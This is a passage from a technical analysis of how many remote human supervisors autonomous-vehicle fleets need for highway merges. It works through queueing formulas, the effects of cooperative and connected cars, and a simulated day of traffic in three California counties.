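Ten supervisors would match the average demand exactly but still miss more than a fifth of the calls. It takes 18 to reach 99% reliability, 21 to reach 99.9% and 29 to reach 99.9999%. As the last column shows, 99.9% reliability still leaves a car to merge alone about once an hour.

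Each further nine takes few extra supervisors because the $k$th supervisor multiplies the unsupervised fraction by a little less than $a/k$. The 20th supervisor roughly halves it, and the 29th cuts it to about a third. Going from 99.9% to 99.9999% of merges supervised takes eight more people and makes unsupervised merges more than a thousand times rarer.

Supervisors are idle 52% of the time in a team of 21 and 66% of the time in a team of 29. These team sizes count posts, each of which must be staffed for all 168 hours of the week. That takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 21 posts require about 88 employees before holidays and sick leave.

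Without the trigger, a human would have to supervise all 3,000 merges. The load would be 25, and 99.9% reliability would take 41 supervisors instead of 21. If the highway is too busy for the limit on $P(C_{in})$ to fall below 1, the operator can set the limit to 1 and staff for every merge, which is expensive but still takes far fewer than one human per car.

A small error in the load can greatly change the fraction of calls that go unsupervised. If tasks take 36 seconds instead of 30, or the conflict probability is 0.48 instead of 0.40, the load rises from 10 to 12. The unsupervised fraction for 21 supervisors then rises from 0.089% to 0.56%, about six times as much. For 29 supervisors it rises 27-fold, to about 14 calls in a million. If the load doubles to 20, as it would at an AV share of 60%, 21 supervisors miss 13% of calls. An operator who promises to supervise 99.9999% of calls therefore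 needs a much more reliable upper limit on the load than one who promises 99%.

### Why one large team needs fewer people

Suppose five companies each run a control centre for a fifth of the traffic. Each centre has an offered load of 2 and needs 8 supervisors for 99.9% reliability, so the five need 40 in total. A single centre handling all the traffic would need 21.

| Separate teams | Offered load of each | Supervisors in each | Total |
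|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 28 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |

A small centre can be overwhelmed while the one next door has idle staff, and in a single team those idle people take the calls. Hampshire and colleagues put this in a formula that approximates the number of busy supervisors by a normal distribution:

$$k \approx a + x\sqrt{a}.$$

The number $x$ depends mainly on the reliability required. The first term is the average work, which is the same however the operator divides it. The second term is the spare staff, which grows with the square root of the work, so a team with four times the work needs only about twice the spare staff.

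The approximation is good enough for planning at 99.9% reliability, where it gives 20 supervisors for a load of 10 when 21 are needed. It is not safe for very high reliability. At 99.9999%, it gives 26 supervisors when 29 are needed, and a team of 26 leaves about 11 calls in a million unsupervised instead of the target of one.

Hampshire and colleagues' estimates for American cities show the same economy of scale. People in Los Angeles drive 13 times as many miles as people in Buffalo, but the Los Angeles area needs only about six times as many remote drivers (83 compared with 13). They therefore expect separate company centres to employ more people in total than a single national centre would. Hickert and colleagues also find savings from pooling in their 2024 simulation of three California counties.

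The rough estimate of one supervisor for every 18 cars assumes that a human supervises every merge for 60 seconds and that no two merges overlap. If calls come at random, a lone supervisor for 18 cars has an offered load of 1 and misses half of them. With pooled supervisors, the ratio gets closer to 18 only as the fleet grows.

| Cars on the highway | Offered load | Supervisors for 99.9% | Cars per supervisor |
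|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 180 | 10 | 21 | 8.6 |
| 900 | 50 | 71 | 12.7 |

If each car makes one merge in an 18-minute trip, the 3,000 merges an hour in the earlier example correspond to 900 cars on the highway at a time. With the trigger and 30-second tasks, 21 supervisors can handle those cars, which is about 43 cars each. The estimate of 18 cars per supervisor is therefore too high for a system that supervises every merge, but a system that uses the trigger can exceed it.

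### A condition the model does not need

Theorem 1 assumes $\lambda < \mu$, meaning that calls must arrive more slowly than one supervisor can handle them. Hickert and colleagues say the system needs this condition to have a steady state, but their own examples violate it. With 30-second tasks, one supervisor can handle 120 calls an hour, while the example above has 1,200. At that traffic level and conflict probability, the condition fails once the AV share passes 3%, and their plots go far beyond that.

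The condition is unnecessary here because it applies to a queue with a single server, where calls wait and the line grows without limit if they arrive too fast. For $k$ servers with a waiting line, the condition would be $\lambda < k\mu$. In a loss system, calls never wait, so the number of busy supervisors stays between 0 and $k$, and the long-run shares exist at any load. If the load is too high, the team misses many calls, and the formula still gives the correct fraction missed.

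The 2024 follow-up by Hickert and colleagues repeats the condition and mistakenly defines the estimate of $\mu$ as the average time per task, which is $1/\mu$. Anyone who reuses their equations has to invert this estimate to get the offered load.

### Only the average task length matters

The proof assumes that task times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short tasks are the most common. With a mean of 30 seconds, 15% of tasks would take less than 5 seconds, which is hard to believe because the human first has to understand the situation. Hickert and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest cutting off the short end of the distribution and simulating the result.

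Hampshire and colleagues point out that the loss formula holds for any distribution of task lengths with the same mean. The unsupervised fraction is the same whether every task takes exactly 30 seconds or half take 10 seconds and half take 50. Because of this property, called insensitivity, the theorem doesn't need to assume a particular distribution of task lengths, which looks like its least realistic assumption.

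The number of supervisors a fleet needs depends heavily on the mean time a supervisor spends on each call. Hickert and colleagues put this mean between 15 and 60 seconds, including the time to understand the scene and take control. At 1,200 calls an hour, 99.9% reliability requires 14 supervisors if the mean is 15 seconds and 35 if it is 60. The mean should include all the time until the supervisor is free for the next car. Wolf and colleagues list other duties that add to this time, such as talking to passengers or police and reporting an accident that happens while the operator is connected.

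The model also limits each supervisor to one car at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways for remote operators to help automated vehicles through road works, found that people could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied handling two than one. If each supervisor could safely handle two merges at once without slowing down, 11 people could do the work of 21. But the participants were alert and rested, and helping a car past a construction site is a different job from steering one into fast traffic, so there is little reason to count on this saving for merges.

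### Calls with a common cause

Insensitivity applies to task lengths, not to arrivals. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a tree that falls across the road. The first car to reach it and the cars behind it all need help for the same reason and for about the same length of time.

When traffic rises and falls predictably, the operator can use the highest rate of the day as $\lambda$, which overstates the need at other hours but still meets the guarantee. A sudden disturbance is much harder to handle. Suppose heavy rain slows the highway for ten minutes, doubling the conflict probability from 0.4 to 0.8 and lengthening the average task from 30 seconds to 45. Calls then arrive at 2,400 an hour, and the load triples from 10 to 30.

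With 21 supervisors, 35% of calls now go unsupervised. That is about 141 merges out of 400, as many as the team would normally miss in five and a half days. A team of 29 does better and misses 15%, or about 61 merges. Under ordinary conditions it would take more than 11 years to miss that many. (These figures apply the steady-state formula to a ten-minute period, which is a fair approximation when tasks last 45 seconds.)

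If this happens once a month, the reliability of the team of 29 over the month falls from 99.9999% to about 99.993%, and nearly all of its unsupervised merges occur in those ten minutes. Keeping even 99.9% reliability during the rain would take 47 supervisors. The very high reliability figures from the loss formula therefore hold only if the load doesn't jump, and an operator who wants 99.9999% should spend more effort on finding out how often it does than on adding a 30th supervisor.

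Every busy ramp has a milder version of this problem. The theorem assumes that merging cars' conflicts are independent, but cars that merge seconds apart meet the same highway traffic. On a ramp with 1,000 vehicles an hour, one arrives every 3.6 seconds, so a dense group of highway cars that takes 30 seconds to pass can affect eight of them. If 30% are autonomous, that means two or three calls close together. On a ramp with 100 vehicles an hour, the same group would usually affect one at most. The formula treats a hundred quiet ramps the same as ten busy ones, but the independence assumption fits the quiet ramps better.

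Hampshire and colleagues adjust their approximation for clustered calls using peakedness, which is the variance of the number of busy remote drivers divided by its mean, assuming there are always enough drivers. Peakedness is 1 for Poisson calls and 4 for calls that arrive in groups of seven with exponential task times. Raising it from 1 to 4 increases their estimate from 102 to 122 remote drivers for New York and from 12 to 18 for Buffalo, so a small centre needs proportionally more extra drivers to handle bursts.

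*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies a waiting line where tasks arrive in groups that grow with the size of the team. Even in a very large system, the number of tasks relative to staff then jumps with every group, whereas single random arrivals would average out. If a bigger fleet means that more cars meet the same fallen tree, spare staff has to grow in proportion to the fleet, and the square-root saving from pooling disappears.

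No team of a sensible size could handle a very large number of simultaneous requests. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote drivers would be needed if automated systems did all American driving. Goodall used the Erlang C formula, which assumes that calls can wait. The paper considers a case in which 147,000 requests arrive at once, or nearly eight for every driver. At that point, only the cars' own ability to stop safely would help.

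### Other jobs for remote drivers

Hampshire and colleagues claim that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers, which looks much better than anything possible for merging. But the job is different. Their remote staff mostly help a car plan a path or identify an object, and in their figures a car needs help only once every 11,000 miles, for ten minutes on average. That was the lowest rate any company reported in 2018 in California's disengagement reports, which the state has since discontinued.

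The claim also doesn't fit their city estimates. It assumes one remote driver for every 200 million miles driven. Their table implies one for every 413 million to 908 million miles, but this counts all driving, and they assume that only a tenth of it is autonomous. If we count only autonomous miles, one remote driver in Buffalo covers as much driving as about 3,100 average Americans do, and one in New York covers as much as about 6,700. These ratios are still enormous, and they depend almost entirely on the 11,000-mile figure.

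A ride-hailing service could instead have a remote human drive every trip from start to finish. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) examines how many drivers such a service needs for a given number of vehicles, and *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services* (Yang, 2023) describes the model in detail. If a driver is free when a customer asks for a ride, the driver takes over the nearest idle vehicle, picks up the customer and completes the trip. If no driver is free, the customer gives up, as in the loss formula.

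Task length depends on the size of the team. With fewer drivers, more vehicles stand idle around the city, so one is usually closer to the customer and the pick-up is shorter. In a hypothetical example, 100 drivers need 30 minutes per ride, including 15 to reach the customer, and complete 200 rides an hour. If cutting the team to 80 shortens the pick-up to 5 minutes, each ride takes 20 minutes and the team completes 240 an hour. Yang proves that fewer drivers can serve more customers when vehicles are scarce relative to demand. When vehicles are plentiful, cutting drivers always reduces the number of rides, but in a large system the operator can cut at least half of the drivers with little effect.

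This reversal can't occur in the model for merging, where adding a supervisor always reduces the unsupervised fraction, because the car that needs help is already on the ramp and the supervisor has no pick-up to make. The type of help matters because a remote human who drives the whole trip is busy for as long as the customer is in the car, so the saving comes only from vehicles that would otherwise stand empty.

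Delivery companies can also schedule when their vehicles need humans. Hu and Samaranayake (2025), in *Vehicle Routing Problems in the Age of Semi-Autonomous Driving*, consider a fleet that can drive itself on some roads and needs remote controllers on the rest. Each vehicle needs one controller while it is on an ordinary road, and that person is free again when it leaves. The planner chooses routes and departure times so that the fleet never needs more controllers than are available. On test networks, using the roads suited to automation cut routing costs by up to 37.5%.

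Under such a plan, no vehicle lacks a controller as long as travel times are exactly as expected. This might suit trucks that can leave the depot ten minutes late. It would be hard to apply to highway merges, where a task lasts 30 seconds and a one-minute traffic delay is enough to make two planned tasks overlap.

Better information could also help a team decide which vehicles to leave waiting. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses compact messages from the vehicles to identify which ones are likely to need an operator's attention. The loss formula treats all calls alike, and if merges take equally long, ranking them doesn't change how many go unsupervised. But fewer of the unsupervised merges could end in a crash if supervisors take those where the highway car is close and leave those where it is barely within reach.

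## Cars that make room for merging cars

A team of supervisors becomes more reliable if it grows or if it gets fewer calls. The number of calls depends partly on the autonomous vehicles (AVs) already on the highway, which can tell a merging car where they are going and can slow down to let it in. Hickert and colleagues calculate how much each behavior lowers the probability of a conflict. Their best-known result, one supervisor for every 47 AVs, depends on both behaviors.

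The paper distinguishes three kinds of AV. An unconnected AV shares nothing, so the trigger treats it like a human driver. A connected AV shares its planned path but does not change how it drives. A cooperative AV shares its path and also adjusts its driving to help others merge.

### Sharing a planned path

The trigger uses a human driver's full reachable distance because nobody knows what the driver will do next. If a car broadcasts its plan, the merging car knows roughly where it will be. Corollary 1 therefore replaces the connected car's reachable distance with its length $l_j$, which can include a safety buffer. If $S$ of the $R$ vehicles on the ring are connected, then

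$$P(C_{in}) \le \frac{1}{c}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{R-S} d_i + \sum_{j=1}^{S} l_j\right).$$

The proof uses the union bound again. In the earlier example of five human drivers on a 1,687.5-metre ring, each with a reach of 168.75 metres, the limit was 0.5. If two of the five cars are connected and each is 5 metres long, the limit falls to 0.31. Adding a 10-metre buffer for each raises it only to 0.32.

However, the proof checks the connected car's planned position only at the end of the horizon. A connected car 60 metres before the merge point passes it in 2 seconds and is 90 metres beyond it after 5. The corollary doesn't count that car, although a merging car could reach the merge point at the same time as it does. The small term is correct if the proof instead checks the position when the merging car plans to arrive. But then safety depends on the merging car's software keeping to its plan, while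 the original trigger relied only on limits to acceleration.

A human driver who brakes suddenly could also disrupt a connected car's plan, but Hickert and colleagues argue that this rarely matters. If the human brakes well before the merge point, the connected car behind is also far from it. If the human is close to the merge point, the connected car has probably already called a supervisor. If the human has just passed the merge point without causing a call, the merging car was still out of reach, so the connected car has at least the whole horizon to react.

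### Cooperation in the worst case

Corollary 2 covers cooperative cars and removes their terms from the sum altogether:

$$P(C_{in}) \le \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{R-S} d_i.$$

Given enough time to plan, a cooperative car can always avoid being at the merge point at the wrong moment. In the example with five cars, this lowers the limit only from 0.306 to 0.300, because the two connected cars contributed a total of only 10 metres.

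The gain is small because cooperative cars can hold back only the drivers behind them. In the worst case, every human driver is between the merge point and the nearest cooperative car, and the stretches of the ring they can reach don't overlap. With 11 human drivers who can each reach a tenth of the ring, the limit is 1.1, which is uninformative. Any useful limit in traffic this dense needs an assumption about the order of the cars.

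### Cooperation in typical traffic

Theorem 2 assumes that every car is equally likely to be anywhere on the ring, independently of the others. It also assumes that the cooperative car nearest the merge point stops if necessary, so that no car behind it can get through. We measure distances as fractions of the ring, so $c = 1$.

Consider one human driver at distance $h$ from the merge point. The driver causes a conflict if $h \le d$ and no cooperative car is closer. Each cooperative car is farther away than $h$ with probability $1-h$, so all $S$ of them are farther away with probability $(1-h)^S$. This is the distribution of the smallest of $S$ random distances, a standard result from order statistics. Averaging over the driver's position gives

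$$\int_0^d (1-h)^S\,dh = \frac{1-(1-d)^{S+1}}{S+1}.$$

For $d = 0.1$ and $S = 5$, this is $(1 - 0.9^6)/6$, or 0.078. Without cooperation it would be 0.1, so the cooperative cars remove 22% of this driver's conflicts.

The theorem gives this expression as a limit on the probability that any vehicle can reach the merge point. That is wrong, because the proof covers only a single human driver. Hickert and colleagues do add up the drivers' probabilities in the worked example that follows. In a ring of 16 cars with 5 cooperative ones, the sum over the other 11 is 0.86. The theorem as stated would give 0.078.

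The sum still counts some situations more than once, and under the theorem's own assumptions we can calculate the exact value. A conflict occurs when the nearest of all 16 cars has a human driver and is within reach. The nearest car is human-driven with probability 11/16, and at least one car is within reach with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, so

$$P(C_{in}) = \frac{11}{16}\left(1-0.9^{16}\right) \approx 0.56.$$

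This way of counting also gives an upper bound that doesn't depend on spacing. If each car is equally likely to be the nearest, the conflict probability is at most the share of cars with human drivers, here 0.69. This bound requires the cars to be in random order. If the five cooperative cars travel in one tight platoon, they block traffic as a single car would, and the nearest car is human-driven about 11 times out of 12.

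### Traffic that bunches behind cooperative cars

A car that slows down for others tends to collect a queue, so human drivers may be more likely to be just behind a cooperative car than elsewhere. Hickert and colleagues consider two versions of this. In the first, the density of human drivers falls exponentially with distance behind the nearest cooperative car, all the way round the ring. The effect is mild, since a driver is about 2.7 times as likely to be just behind that car as just ahead of it. In the second, the drivers ahead of the cooperative car are spread evenly.

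| Cooperative cars out of 16 | Independent positions | Bunched behind | Bunched behind, even ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 15 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The table shows the conflict probability for one human driver with $d = 0.1$. In the first bunched version, the probability is 44% below 0.1 with 5 cooperative cars and 69% below it with 16, although with 16 there are no human drivers left to hold back.

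Most of the reduction comes from blocking. In the first version, bunching alone would lower the probability only from 0.1 to 0.089 with 5 cooperative cars, and would raise it to 0.106 with 15. The reductions are smaller when cars can't reach as far. If $d$ is 0.01, 5 cooperative cars remove 30% of a driver's conflicts and 15 remove 42%.

Hickert and colleagues chose these distributions partly because the integrals are manageable, and they suggest using traffic simulations to find the real one.

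### The 99.9999% result and the ratio of one to 47

The 99.9999% coverage at a 30% AV share comes from applying the loss formula to the bunched traffic. Hickert and colleagues report that without cooperation, the same team covers just over 90% of triggered merges. MIT News gives that figure as below 99%.

The ratio of one supervisor to 47 AVs matches one of the settings in the paper's plots, where 7,000 vehicles an hour enter the highway and a team of 45 supervisors spends an average of 60 seconds on each task. If 30% of the vehicles are AVs, 2,100 AVs merge each hour, or 46.7 per supervisor. The 47 appears to count AVs merging in an hour, not AVs in the fleet or on the road at one time. If each AV merges once in an 18-minute trip, 630 are on the highway at once, or 14 per supervisor.

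The reliability figure also applies here. If all 2,100 merges needed a supervisor, the offered load would be 35. Summing over the 11 human drivers in the second bunched version gives a conflict probability of 0.57, so the load is 20 and about 6 calls in 10 million go unsupervised. Other ways of calculating the conflict probability give very different reliabilities for the same team.

| Highway AVs and method | Conflict probability | Reliability with 45 supervisors |
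|---|---|---|
| Connected or cooperative, worst-case limit | 1 | 98.3% |
| Connected, exact value for independent positions | 0.69 | 99.995% |
| Cooperative, sum for independent positions | 0.86 | 99.8% |
| Cooperative, sum for bunched traffic | 0.57 | 99.9999% |
| Cooperative, exact value for independent positions | 0.56 | 99.99996% |

The exact value for independent positions supports the 99.9999% figure without any bunching, but it also makes the benefit of cooperation look smaller. The reported rise from just over 90% to 99.9999% implies that cooperation makes unsupervised merges almost 100,000 times rarer, while the two exact values give a factor of about 130. Much of the reported gap arises because the limit without cooperation has already passed 1, so it greatly overstates the number of calls.

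A factor of 130 is still large and supports Wu's comment to MIT News that the best way to improve reliability is to prevent the need for supervision. These probabilities all leave out highway cars that come within reach later in the merge. Including those cars would raise the load in every row.

### Why reliability dips and recovers

As the share of AVs rises, there are more merges to supervise but fewer human drivers on the highway. With cooperative cars in independent positions, the load is proportional to the AV share times the human share, so it is largest when half the cars are AVs. The loads below use the same traffic and task length as before, and the values for independent positions are exact.

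| AV share | Unconnected | Connected | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| 31% | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 48 | 34 | 24 |
| 69% | 65 | 34 | 20 |
| 87.5% | 83 | 23 | 10 |

The load keeps growing with the AV share if the cars are unconnected. With cooperative cars, a team of 45 misses about 1 call in a million at a 31% share and 34 in a million at 50%, but the miss rate falls again at higher shares. An operator who hires for a 30% share can therefore find the team too small a few years later, even though it would be large enough again once AVs make up most of the traffic.

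Hickert and colleagues notice that the number of calls starts to fall at a lower AV share with cooperative cars than with connected ones, but they leave the reason open. The exact values suggest that this happens because cooperative cars remove the conflicts of drivers behind them as well as their own. Connected cars remove only their own conflicts, and their load peaks near a 60% share.

### Braking to hold others back

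Theorem 2 treats a cooperative car as a barrier wherever it is, even 10 metres before the merge point. But a real car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop when braking hard at 6 m/s². If cooperative cars within the last 75 metres can't hold anyone back, the conflict probability for one human driver is 0.093 instead of 0.078, so cooperation removes 7% of that driver's conflicts instead of 22%. For all 11 drivers together, the conflict probability rises from 0.56 to 0.65, and the team of 45 misses about 13 calls in a million instead of 0.4.

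A car braking at a gentler 3 m/s² needs 150 metres to stop, nearly the whole 168.75-metre reach. Cooperation therefore works well only if the highway car is alerted to the merge long before the trigger would call a supervisor. Hickert and colleagues acknowledge that the car needs time to plan and assume that it slows gradually enough for the drivers behind to respond.

Those drivers may have little margin. A cooperative car might be travelling at 67 miles per hour, 150 metres before the merge point, when a merging car is 6 seconds away from that point. The cooperative car has to brake steadily at 3.3 m/s², slowing to 22 miles per hour, to be 30 metres short of the merge point when the merging car arrives. If the driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds later and brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by 30 metres, which is the whole gap for a driver who was following one second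 behind.

Short gaps are common. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 drivers in a simulator and varied the share of automated trucks around them. Drivers spent 28.5% of their following time less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead when the truck share was 20%, and 18.1% when it was 80%. The drop came from drivers keeping longer gaps behind trucks and having more trucks to follow, not from their becoming more careful.

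That result doesn't carry over to automated cars, and some evidence points the other way. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Reddy and others that found shorter following times behind AVs than behind human-driven vehicles. Differences between individual drivers also accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in their main measures, so a braking rule that suits the average follower could be dangerous for many others.

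On a highway with several lanes, unlike on the single-lane ring, a driver stuck behind a slowing car can also pull out and pass it. In the 2024 follow-up, Hickert and colleagues instead have the highway AV cooperate by moving into the next lane when there is space. This avoids most of the braking, but the AV no longer holds back the human driver behind it, who can move up into the gap.

### Whose cars cooperate

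The theorem assumes that every AV helps every other AV. If two manufacturers each make half of the AVs, and their cars cooperate only with cars from the same manufacturer, a merging car gets help from an average of 2.5 of the 16 highway cars instead of 5. If the other AVs behave like unconnected ones, the conflict probability rises from 0.56 to 0.69, and the team of 45 misses about 100 times as many calls.

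A shared standard would have to specify the message format and who gives way. *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a typical approach, in which cars on the ramp request a place and cars on the highway grant it. Manufacturers might disagree about how readily a car should grant a place, because doing so delays the highway car's passengers but saves the merging car's operator money on supervision.

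### Research on merging in mixed traffic

Recent work on cooperative merging is encouraging but does not measure how many conflicts a supervisor would still have to handle. *HCOMC* (2025) combines planning the order in which cars merge with lane changes on a two-lane highway, and reports better safety, traffic flow and fuel use than the methods it compares against. It models human drivers with an extension of the Intelligent Driver Model.

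The review *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) warns that the model's use in cooperative merging isn't rigorously grounded in how people behave. A simulated driver doesn't get annoyed at being held back or try to close the gap. If real drivers do, they will cause more conflicts than these simulations show.

*TGLD* (2025) includes a real person in the scene through a driving simulator at Tsinghua University. The merging AV chooses a gap based on how cooperative the surrounding vehicles seem, so it doesn't rely on everyone giving way. This is a more realistic starting point than Theorem 2, though most of the vehicles start at only 15 metres per second, about 34 miles per hour.

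*Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* reviews one approach that chooses the best slot for the merging car but assumes that a large enough gap already exists. In dense traffic, creating that gap is the hardest part and the reason cars need to cooperate.

### Lost and late messages

Connected cars share their plans by radio, which is unreliable. *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025) notes that most current methods assume ideal or simplified channels in which every message arrives. *CooperScene* (2026) finds that message losses and delays are unavoidable on real channels and vary over time, because vehicles move, signals interfere and many senders compete for the same airtime.

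A short delay is the easier problem. At 30 metres per second, a message that arrives 100 milliseconds late is out of date by 3 metres, which a buffer can absorb. A buffer can also absorb position errors, but they may still cause false detections. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) shows that errors in satellite positioning alone can create ghost vehicles, when a car fails to match the data it receives by radio with the data from its own sensors. A ghost vehicle near the merge point could trigger an unnecessary call to a supervisor.

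Lost messages matter less if cars send their intentions repeatedly. In the intersection simulations of *SIGN-MAPPO* (2026), collisions and travel times hardly changed when 10% to 50% of these messages were lost. But a lost request mattered most when cars competed for the same space at the same moment, as they do in a merge that triggers a call. *CADET* (2026) finds that when network delays are bad, sharing intentions directly between vehicles works better than relying on perception from a remote server, which favours the kind of message Corollary 1 requires.

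Messages may also have to travel through other cars. *LAST-V2X* (2026) simulated a line of cars in which the first braked hard while out of the third car's radio range and hidden from it by the second. When the second car relayed the warning, the third braked 1.49 seconds after the first and avoided a collision in all ten runs. On a highway with many human drivers, there may be no connected car in the right place to relay a warning.

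The safest response to a missing plan is to treat the sender as unconnected and use its full reachable distance again. If each of five connected cars loses its plan 10% of the time, this adds only about 0.05 to the limit in Corollary 1. A region-wide radio failure is far worse because it disconnects every AV at once. In the example with 45 supervisors, it raises the conflict probability from 0.56 to 0.81, and the team misses about one call in 1,000, almost 3,000 times as many as before.

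## A simulated day on the highways of three California counties

The team sizes calculated so far are based on assumed traffic, such as 10,000 vehicles an hour and a conflict probability of 0.4. In their 2024 follow-up, Hickert and colleagues reconstructed one day of traffic on real highways and counted how many supervisors it would have needed at each second. They found that remote supervision required more than 99% fewer people than watching every autonomous car for its whole trip. Almost all of that reduction comes from assuming that the cars need no help between merges.

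### From sensor counts to supervised merges

The method, Data-Informed Safety-Critical Event Simulation (DISCES), starts with data from road sensors. Caltrans, the state's transport department, has nearly 40,000 of them on California's freeways, and they report vehicle counts every 30 seconds. Hickert and colleagues took the counts for Wednesday 1 August 2018, as an example of a standard weekday, and combined them with lane-by-lane maps of the interstates in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties.

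Sensors count cars but don't track their routes. If 100 cars pass one sensor and 100 pass the next, with an unmonitored exit and on-ramp between them, the same 100 cars may have stayed on the highway, or 40 may have left and 40 others joined. To fill such gaps, the team used a tool in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, that searches for a set of routes whose combined traffic matches the counts. Many sets of routes can fit the same counts, so the team did not expect to recreate the day exactly. They wanted to know how many supervisors an operator would need on days like 1 August.

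SUMO then simulated 24 hours of traffic, moving every vehicle in one-second steps. The simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with parameter values taken from German highway drivers. Hickert and colleagues report that American values produced similar traffic but more simulation artefacts.

In the simulation, a merge point is any junction where fewer lanes leave than enter. There are 616 in Los Angeles County, 289 in San Bernardino and 192 in Orange, or 1,097 in total. The count includes places where the highway itself loses a lane, so one car can need a supervisor several times in a trip. It excludes on-ramps that continue as their own lane.

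At each second, the program counted the autonomous cars that met the trigger with a 5-second horizon. The highest count of the day is the number of supervisors needed to cover every triggered merge. The team repeated this in each county for unconnected, connected and cooperative cars, at AV shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, which makes 27 scenarios. Cooperative cars change lanes to make room.

The table gives the peak number of humans in each scenario, along with two baselines. In one, a human watches each AV for as long as it is on the interstate. In the other, a human supervises each merge, even onto an empty road.

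| County | AV share | Whole trip | Every merge | Unconnected | Connected | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 25% | 5,067 | 38 | 32 | 29 | 25 |
| | 50% | 10,181 | 60 | 48 | 41 | 36 |
| | 75% | 15,329 | 82 | 67 | 49 | 38 |
| Orange | 25% | 3,406 | 42 | 24 | 22 | 24 |
| | 50% | 6,785 | 75 | 45 | 37 | 30 |
| | 75% | 10,025 | 101 | 59 | 41 | 37 |
| San Bernardino | 25% | 3,400 | 46 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
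| | 50% | 6,813 | 77 | 35 | 27 | 33 |
| | 75% | 10,171 | 111 | 49 | 30 | 30 |

The number of merge points is a poor guide to demand. Los Angeles has more than three times as many merge points as Orange County and more cars on the road, but at every AV share, fewer cars are merging at its busiest moment than at Orange County's.

### Where the 99% comes from

In Los Angeles at a 50% AV share, supervising every car continuously takes 10,181 people at the peak. Supervising only merges takes 60, a 99.4% reduction. The reachability-based trigger then lowers the number to 48, and connected and cooperative driving lowers it to 36. Limiting supervision to merges therefore accounts for 10,121 of the 10,145 people saved. Across all nine combinations of county and AV share, this step alone reduces staffing by between 98.6% and 99.5%.

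The later steps still matter to an operator that has decided to supervise only merges, because reducing the staff from 60 people to 36 cuts the payroll by 40%. Across the nine combinations, the trigger with cooperative cars needs 34% to 73% fewer people than supervising every merge. But these savings provide little evidence about whether the first step is justified.

Hickert and colleagues assume that the software can handle an open lane by itself, but even a low rate of other problems would change the totals. In the Los Angeles scenario, an average of 5,317 autonomous cars are on the interstates at once. At the simulated average speed of about 50 miles per hour, they cover roughly 265,000 miles every hour. If each car also needed a human for 30 seconds every 100 miles, perhaps for debris or roadworks, that would occupy an average of 22 more people, compared with only 11 for merges with cooperative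 cars. At the much lower rate that Hampshire and colleagues used, one ten-minute request every 11,000 miles, the extra help would occupy about four people.

The whole-trip baseline assumes that a human can switch instantly from a car that leaves the interstate to one that has just arrived, and it ignores the rest of each trip. A safety driver has to stay in the car for the whole trip, so the scheme would replace more than 10,181 in-car humans. Because the study covers only the interstate part of each trip, it doesn't measure how much remote help those cars need on city streets.

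### How often highway traffic is within reach

The simulation also gives the fraction of merging time in which a highway vehicle was within reach, which the earlier paper had to assume. This fraction is the average number of supervisors needed with unconnected cars divided by the average number of cars merging. It was about 81% in Los Angeles, 60% in Orange County and 40% in San Bernardino, and it barely changed with the AV share.

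The conflict probability of 0.4 in the earlier staffing plots therefore fits San Bernardino but is only half the value for Los Angeles. The county values are averages over the whole day, including the night, so rush-hour values are probably higher. They also describe single moments, so the share of merges that produce a call at some point must be at least as large. This means the trigger saves at most a fifth of the work in dense urban traffic.

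### Very short tasks

The peaks in the table depend on how long a supervisor stays with each car, which is very short in the simulation. A task lasts only from the first triggered second to the last. This is about 6 seconds at most for a car that merges smoothly at 20 metres per second, and longer for a car that has to slow down or wait.

The study doesn't give the average task length, but its other figures fit tasks of roughly this length. In Los Angeles at a 50% share, an average of 20 of the 5,317 cars (0.38%) are merging at any moment. If merges last 6 seconds, each car merges about once every 27 minutes. If they lasted 30 seconds, each car would merge less than once every two hours of driving, which is hard to believe for urban interstates. The earlier rough estimate of 5.55% is about 15 times as high, mainly because it allowed 60 seconds per merge.

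In the earlier paper, Hickert and colleagues allowed 15 to 60 seconds per merge. The simulation omits anything a supervisor does before the trigger or after the merge, and the researchers leave buffer time between tasks to future work. If tasks average 6 seconds in the simulation but take 15 in practice, the average load for cooperative cars in Los Angeles at a 50% share rises from 11.3 to 28. By the loss formula, a team of 36 then misses about one call in 38, without allowing for rush hour. At 30 seconds per task, the average load is 56 and the same team misses 39% of calls.

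The claim that merge supervision needs few people is fairly robust, although the specific team sizes are not. An average of 56 busy supervisors is still about 99% below the 5,317 needed to watch every car, and the reduction would be about 98% even with 60-second tasks.

### What cooperation adds

Hickert and colleagues report that cooperative cars performed best in seven of the nine combinations of county and AV share, including two ties with connected cars in San Bernardino. In the other two combinations, connected cars needed fewer supervisors than cooperative cars (27 versus 33 in San Bernardino at a 50% share, and 22 versus 24 in Orange County at 25%). The team suggests that cooperation may be less necessary on San Bernardino's emptier highways.

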